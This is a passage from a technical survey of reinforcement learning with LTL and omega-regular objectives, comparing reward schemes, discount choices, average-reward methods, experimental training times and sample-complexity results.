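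Starting all estimates at 0 meets this condition. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that repeated updates then converge to the correct values at γ = 1, but only for a fixed strategy and known transition probabilities. The estimates in the two-state example also start at 0, but they still become inaccurate because Q-learning takes a maximum over estimates that contain sampling noise.

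Another remedy is to remove the loops in which the errors persist. Chang and Bansal prove that Q-learning with γ = 1 converges for reachability if the agent can't stay forever among states where the run has not yet ended. The expected time until the run ends then serves the same purpose as a discount factor. In the two-state example, this would mean deleting *b*, after which each step ends the run with probability 3/4. In general, it means merging each region where the agent can stay forever into a single state. RR leaves many of these regions in place, such as a corridor where a robot can move back and forth without taking an accepting transition. Finding them requires knowing which transitions are possible, and Chang and Bansal name handling arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

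### How close to 1 is close enough?

Hahn and colleagues instead keep γ below 1 and rely on Blackwell optimality. A strategy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it maximises discounted reward for every γ between that threshold and 1. Such a strategy always exists in a finite MDP. If every strategy has a finite expected total reward, a Blackwell-optimal strategy also maximises the undiscounted total. The total reward is at most 1 under RR, and the expected total is at most 1/(1−ζ) under TR, so both schemes meet this condition. Q-learning with a high enough γ therefore finds a strategy that is optimal without discounting, and if ζ is also high enough, that strategy maximises the satisfaction probability.

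The guaranteed bound on the threshold is useless in practice. For an MDP with *n* states, whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators no larger than *M*, the threshold is at most

1 − 1/((*n*!)² · 2^(2*n*+3) · *M*^(2*n*²)).

For three states and *M* = 100, the smallest *M* that allows ζ = 0.99, the bound on γ is about 1 − 5×10^−41. As with the worst-case ζ, a program would round such a γ to 1 and lose the contraction that discounting provides. The bound covers the worst possible MDP, and the real threshold can be much lower, as in riskReward, where it is 0.9987. But the real threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities and on ζ, so Hahn and colleagues leave γ as a parameter for the user to tune.

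The order in which the parameters approach their limits also matters. Hahn and colleagues note that Q-learning works if α goes to 0 with γ fixed, and γ goes to 1 afterwards. The estimates then settle on the correct discounted values for each γ before γ rises. In the opposite order, γ is already 1 during learning, and the errors of the two-state example return. By the same reasoning, ζ has to stay fixed while γ rises, since DR turns into SR if ζ reaches 1 first.

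A γ just below 1 gives only weak protection against inflated estimates. With γ = 0.99999 and α = 0.1, each update of *b* shrinks an inflated Q(0, *b*) by one part in a million, so halving the error takes about 690,000 updates. TR is the scheme most vulnerable to this problem, and inflated estimates did occur under it in the 2020 experiments.

### Average reward instead of discounting

A learner can also maximise its average reward per step over an endless run, which needs neither γ nor ζ. The translation by Le and colleagues, which preserves optimal strategies, works only because the reward can depend on memory. They give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and one that never visits both end up driving the same loop for ever, so without memory in the reward they would have the same average.

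Their construction starts from the product of the MDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton. It selects regions where the agent can satisfy the objective forever and prescribes one action for each state there. The agent earns 1 at every step in such a region until it deviates from the prescribed actions, after which it earns nothing. Without the prescribed actions, an agent could stay in a good region and collect the full reward while avoiding the accepting part.

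A run's long-run average reward is 1 if it settles into a prescribed pattern and 0 otherwise. In riskReward, the safe strategy averages 1 and the risky one 0.9, because steps between accepting transitions also earn reward. A strategy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability, without the extra error term in RR's guarantee.

This version requires the designer to know which transitions are possible. Otherwise, the reward scheme has to store every product transition seen so far and recalculate the good regions from that record. Discovering a new transition cancels an earlier deviation. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions. For example, 8 product states and 2 actions give 128 conceivable transitions and therefore 2^128 possible records, about 3×10^38. An agent would encounter only a tiny fraction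 of them.

To learn from this reward, Le and colleagues use discounting again. At stage *k*, their algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/*k*, to within 1/*k* of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/*k*². These failure probabilities sum to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every strategy from some stage onwards is exactly optimal. But the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage, and no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal strategy within a fixed time when the transition probabilities are unknown. Their algorithm also doesn't reach γ = 0.99999 until stage 100,000.

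Palasamudram and colleagues object that these discount factors are unrelated to the structure of the MDP, and that Le and colleagues did not implement their method. Both points are fair. They are wrong, however, to say that Le and colleagues prove only that the strategies' values approach the optimum. The theorem shows that the strategies are exactly optimal from some stage onwards. Palasamudram and colleagues' own algorithm for reachability uses no rewards, but it is not model-free because it builds a partial model of the MDP. At stage *k*, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^*k*, which eventually becomes correct.

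Kazemi and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2020 paper, keep the learning model-free by restricting the problem. They assume that the agent can get from any state of the MDP to any other, and they consider only objectives that no finite stretch of behaviour can spoil. The best satisfaction probability is then always 0 or 1, so a gamble that can fail permanently, like the one in riskReward, can't arise. The automaton might still get stuck, so the agent can reset it to its initial state for a penalty. The learner, Differential Q-learning, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward at each step instead of discounting. These restrictions allow the requirement that a cleaning robot keep returning to its charger, but not the rule that it must never enter the stairwell, because entering once would violate that rule permanently.

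## Which schemes learned well in experiments?

RR gives its reward late, TR gives noisy rewards, and DR needs a learner that accepts variable discounts. To measure how these differences affect learning, Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning with each scheme, and with SR, on 11 small models. Q-learning was fastest with RR and DR and struggled with TR. It was slow with SR, but it found good strategies even on riskReward, the model that shows SR is unfaithful.

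### The 2020 experiments

The authors used their own software, which *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Mungojerrie takes a finite model of the environment and an automaton, and trains a learning algorithm on the two together. The learner receives only states and rewards. After training, Mungojerrie passes the learned strategy to a model checker, a program that uses the full model to compute the probability that the strategy satisfies the objective. The authors can therefore tell a good strategy from one that the learner merely estimates to be good.

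The products of the 11 models with their automata have between 8 and 462 states. In every model except frozenSmall, some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1. The best possible probability in frozenSmall is 0.823. For each model and scheme, Hahn and colleagues tried an average of 1,575 combinations of ζ, the learning rate, the rate of random exploration, and the number and length of episodes. They also varied whether the learning rate fell over time. They kept γ at 0.99999, and report that lower values gave very similar results. With three runs per combination, the search took 207,900 runs and more than 100 days of computing time.

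They then filtered the combinations in two ways. Criterion 1 uses only the learner's own estimate of the reward it will collect from the initial state, which a designer would have even without a model. They took the highest estimates as a guide to the maximum achievable reward and dropped every combination whose average estimate was not within 5 per cent of that maximum. For criterion 2, they used the model checker and dropped every combination whose strategies had an average satisfaction probability more than 1 per cent below the best possible.

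The table gives training times in seconds for seven of the models. The first time listed for each model is for the fastest combination that passed Criterion 1. A second time, after "then", appears only where that combination failed Criterion 2, and is for the fastest combination that passed both.

| Model | Product states | RR | TR | DR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| riskReward | 8 | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07, then 0.07 | 0.97 |
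| deferred | 41 | 0.11 | 0.04, then 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| grid5x5 | 75 | 1.56 | 6.97, then 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| frozenLarge | 192 | 0.94 | 6.47, then 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| windy | 240 | 3.34, then 3.64 | 29.37, then 35.18 | 1.14 | 18.64 |
| windyStoch | 260 | 42.94, then 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| othergrid6 | 352 | 1.06, then 1.17 | 5.31, then 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |

The fastest combination under Criterion 1 gave a poor strategy on six of the 11 models with RR, seven with TR, two with DR and none with SR. These counts probably matter more to a designer than the times. On riskReward, avoiding the bad RR combination adds no measurable time, but someone without a model checker can't know which combination is bad.

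After both filters, RR is faster than DR on seven of the 11 models, but DR wins by larger margins. RR is at best about twice as fast, on frozenLarge, while DR is more than three times as fast on grid5x5 and windy, and twelve times as fast on windyStoch. The best RR combinations take 61.4 seconds in total across all the models, and the best DR combinations take 11.7. Without windyStoch, the totals are 9.1 and 7.5 seconds. Hahn and colleagues conclude that RR and DR perform similarly, which is fair for most of these models, but RR's slowness on windyStoch is a reason to prefer DR where the software allows it.

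Trivedi and colleagues attribute DR's better record under Criterion 1 to its lower variance. DR removes the randomness of RR's coin but not that of the environment. In riskReward, the risky strategy fails one time in ten, so a run of successes can make it look perfect under either scheme. This model is one of the two on which Criterion 1 misled DR.

Some of RR's slowness may come from the order in which Q-learning makes its updates. When the only reward arrives at the end of an episode, ordinary Q-learning may carry it back by only one state per episode. Chang and Bansal store each episode and apply the updates in reverse, which carries the reward back to the start in one pass. On a standard set of verification benchmarks, this version of their reachability learner found the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method. RR turns an omega-regular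 objective into a reachability problem, so the same change might help RR.

### Why SR passed and TR did not

SR's clean record is the oddest result, because a learner that maximised SR on riskReward would choose the risky strategy and fail Criterion 2. The selected combination passed, so Q-learning had not maximised the reward. In the idealised version of the model, with γ = 0.99999, the risky strategy is worth about 90,000 under SR and the safe one about 50,000. If the estimates start at 0, no single update can raise the largest of them by more than the learning rate α, so with α = 0.1, reaching 90,000 takes at least 900,000 updates. Until then, an estimate depends partly on how often the agent has tried a strategy, and the safe strategy can have the higher estimate. With enough further training, the agent would switch to the risky strategy, which is worse.

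SR's times are slow partly because of the filter. SR's estimates keep growing as long as training continues, so Criterion 1 discards most combinations and keeps those with the longest training. SR might have appeared much faster under a filter based only on the strategies.

Criterion 1 also works badly for TR because it keeps the highest estimates, which have the largest errors. Q-learning overestimated the value of the initial state by a factor of up to about 3.5. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to the high γ and the variance of TR's rewards, which adds to Q-learning's usual tendency to overestimate.

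The choice of models made this contrast sharper. Under RR and DR, but not TR, estimates that start at 0 have an upper limit, which is almost equal to the correct value if some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1. Ten of the 11 models have such a strategy, so Q-learning could barely overestimate their initial values under RR or DR.

Hahn and colleagues suggest trying Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables of estimates and uses one to choose the best action and the other to estimate its value. A run of lucky outcomes in one table then causes less overestimation, though the method tends to underestimate values instead. They conclude that TR is "not well suited for Q-learning", but don't know whether its problems extend to other algorithms or whether another algorithm could make better use of its frequent rewards.

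### How far the 2020 results carry

The published times come from the fastest of about 1,575 combinations of settings, each run only three times. The authors picked the ranges for these settings by hand. The average run in the search took more than 40 seconds, whereas most of the published RR and DR times are below two seconds. The published times therefore show how fast each scheme can be with nearly ideal settings, which a designer facing a new problem wouldn't have.

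These models also provide little evidence about the threshold for ζ, which matters only when no strategy is certain to succeed. Only frozenSmall could have shown the effect of a ζ below that threshold. Every product was small enough for a table of estimates, so the experiments don't show how the schemes behave with neural networks.

The choice of automaton can matter as much as the reward. In the Mungojerrie paper, Hahn and colleagues compare two automata for the same objective, "from some point on x always holds, or y holds infinitely often". The agent enters one of two long chains of states at random. In one chain it sees x for a long time and then only y, and in the other it sees y for a long time and then only x. One automaton lets the agent commit too early to "x always holds". After 2,000 episodes with this automaton, Q-learning mostly found strategies that succeed with probability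 0.5, whereas with the other it reliably found strategies that succeed with probability 1.

### How much experience is enough?

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied how the amount of experience a learner needs depends on the environment. They tested five reward schemes in a modified version of Mungojerrie: RR, TR (called Zeta-acc), DR (called Zeta-discount), the scheme with two discount factors, and the 2014 reward of Sadigh and colleagues. They combined each with Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), which updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next rather than that of the best available action.

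The simplest task Yang and colleagues used has one decision. The right action leads to a goal with probability *p*, and the wrong one leads to a permanent trap with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in place and can try again, so always choosing the right action succeeds with certainty. They varied *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001 and measured how often the learned strategy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. They also used a grid world with trap cells, in which the agent fails to move with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

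All 15 pairs of scheme and learner needed more samples as the chance of moving on fell. Yang and colleagues didn't set out to rank the schemes. They chose learning and exploration rates that let every pair converge, so TR worked on these small tasks, even with ordinary Q-learning.

They also proved that no algorithm can escape this dependence. Take two copies of the one-decision task in which the right and wrong actions have changed places. Until the agent has seen a move to the goal or the trap, the copies look identical. The satisfaction probabilities of any strategy in the two copies add up to 1, so no strategy is close to optimal in both. After *N* samples, the agent has still seen nothing useful with probability at least (1−*p*)^*N*, and in at least one of the copies it then picks a bad strategy at least half the time. To keep the overall chance of failure below δ, it therefore needs

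N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 15 samples at *p* = 0.1 and about 1,609 at *p* = 0.001. It grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment, even among environments with the same few states and actions.

The theorem covers every LTL objective that cannot be decided in a fixed number of steps, including both of the cleaning robot's rules, to stay out of the stairwell and to keep returning to the charger. For an objective like "a holds now and at the next step", there are algorithms with the standard guarantee of learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learned strategy is within ε of the best after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

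This result is compatible with faithfulness, which concerns the strategies that maximise the reward, not how long a learner takes to find one. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that the reward with two discount factors does have a PAC guarantee once both factors are fixed. With γ = 0.99999, everything after roughly the first 460,000 steps changes the total by at most 0.01, out of a maximum of 1, so a learner can ignore it.

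But the guarantee applies to the reward, and actions with nearly equal rewards can have very different satisfaction probabilities. If *p* is one in ten million, the right action in the one-decision task is worth just under 0.01 at this γ, and the wrong one is worth 0. A learner that is accurate to within 0.01 may choose either, although the right action always succeeds and the wrong one always fails.

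Yang and colleagues add that the same proof method applies to RR, but this holds only if the learner's γ, fixed below 1, counts as part of the reward. At γ = 1, the RR value in the one-decision task equals the satisfaction probability, so their impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee.

Extra knowledge of the environment restores the guarantee for the original objective. If the agent in the one-decision task is told that *p* is at least 0.001, it can make about 1,609 attempts, guess if nothing has happened, and be wrong at most one time in ten. More generally, Palasamudram and colleagues note that PAC algorithms exist for learners that are given the smallest non-zero transition probability. Yang and colleagues list other alternatives, such as choosing an objective that can be decided in a fixed number of steps, or accepting an algorithm that outputs a bound on how far its strategy is from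 optimal, even if that bound is sometimes uninformative.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later published an algorithm that relies on extra knowledge, in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). The designer has to know or assume the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a finite run must be before it shows, with high probability, the same recurring behaviour as an infinite one. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in this time, 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. The impossibility theorem implies that the recurrence time must grow as *p* shrinks in the one-decision task, so the bound on the number of samples grows too.

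*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds for a narrower class of objectives, assuming the learner can sample any state and action at will. It leaves the extension to omega-regular objectives to future work.

### Learning without resets

In all the 2020 experiments, the agent returned to the initial state after each episode. A robot in a real building may have no such reset. Kazemi and colleagues, including Trivedi, tested learning without resets in the version of their average-reward paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. They report that average-reward learning is more effective in this setting than methods based on discounting.

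Their main guarantee still requires that the agent can get from any state to any other (a communicating MDP) and that no finite stretch of behaviour can spoil the objective (absolute liveness). The second condition excludes the ban on ever entering the stairwell. A designer can instead require that the robot eventually stop entering the stairwell for good, but this weaker rule permits any finite number of falls.

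The comparison by Kazemi and colleagues leaves out TR but includes RR and the scheme with two discount factors, which Hahn and colleagues treat as equivalent to DR. On each of ten benchmarks, Kazemi's team drew 200 random combinations of settings per method and trained with each for 10 million steps without resets. On every benchmark, at least one combination for the average-reward method reached satisfaction probability 1. On many of the benchmarks, no combination for the discounting methods succeeded.

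This is strong evidence about learning without resets, but the older methods rely on resets, which the test removes. RR works by ending runs, and in all the older methods the automaton can enter a state from which it can't return. If this happens early in the agent's only run, the agent may never see the rest of the product. The average-reward method lets the agent reset the automaton but penalizes it for doing so.

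When Kazemi and colleagues allowed the discounting methods to reset and tuned every method by hand, average reward lost its advantage. Average reward, RR and the two-discount scheme were each fastest on three of the ten benchmarks, and they tied on the tenth. On frozenSmall, average reward took 0.99 seconds, compared with 20.23 for RR and 9.88 for the two-discount scheme. On doublegrid, the largest grid, average reward took 16.43 seconds, compared with 3.45 and 3.09. However, it had to learn in one unbroken run, while the others restarted from a good state.

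DR's twelvefold lead on windyStoch also looks less important beside the 2026 times. On a model of the same name and size but with a larger product, RR took 3.91 seconds and the two-discount scheme took 2.53.
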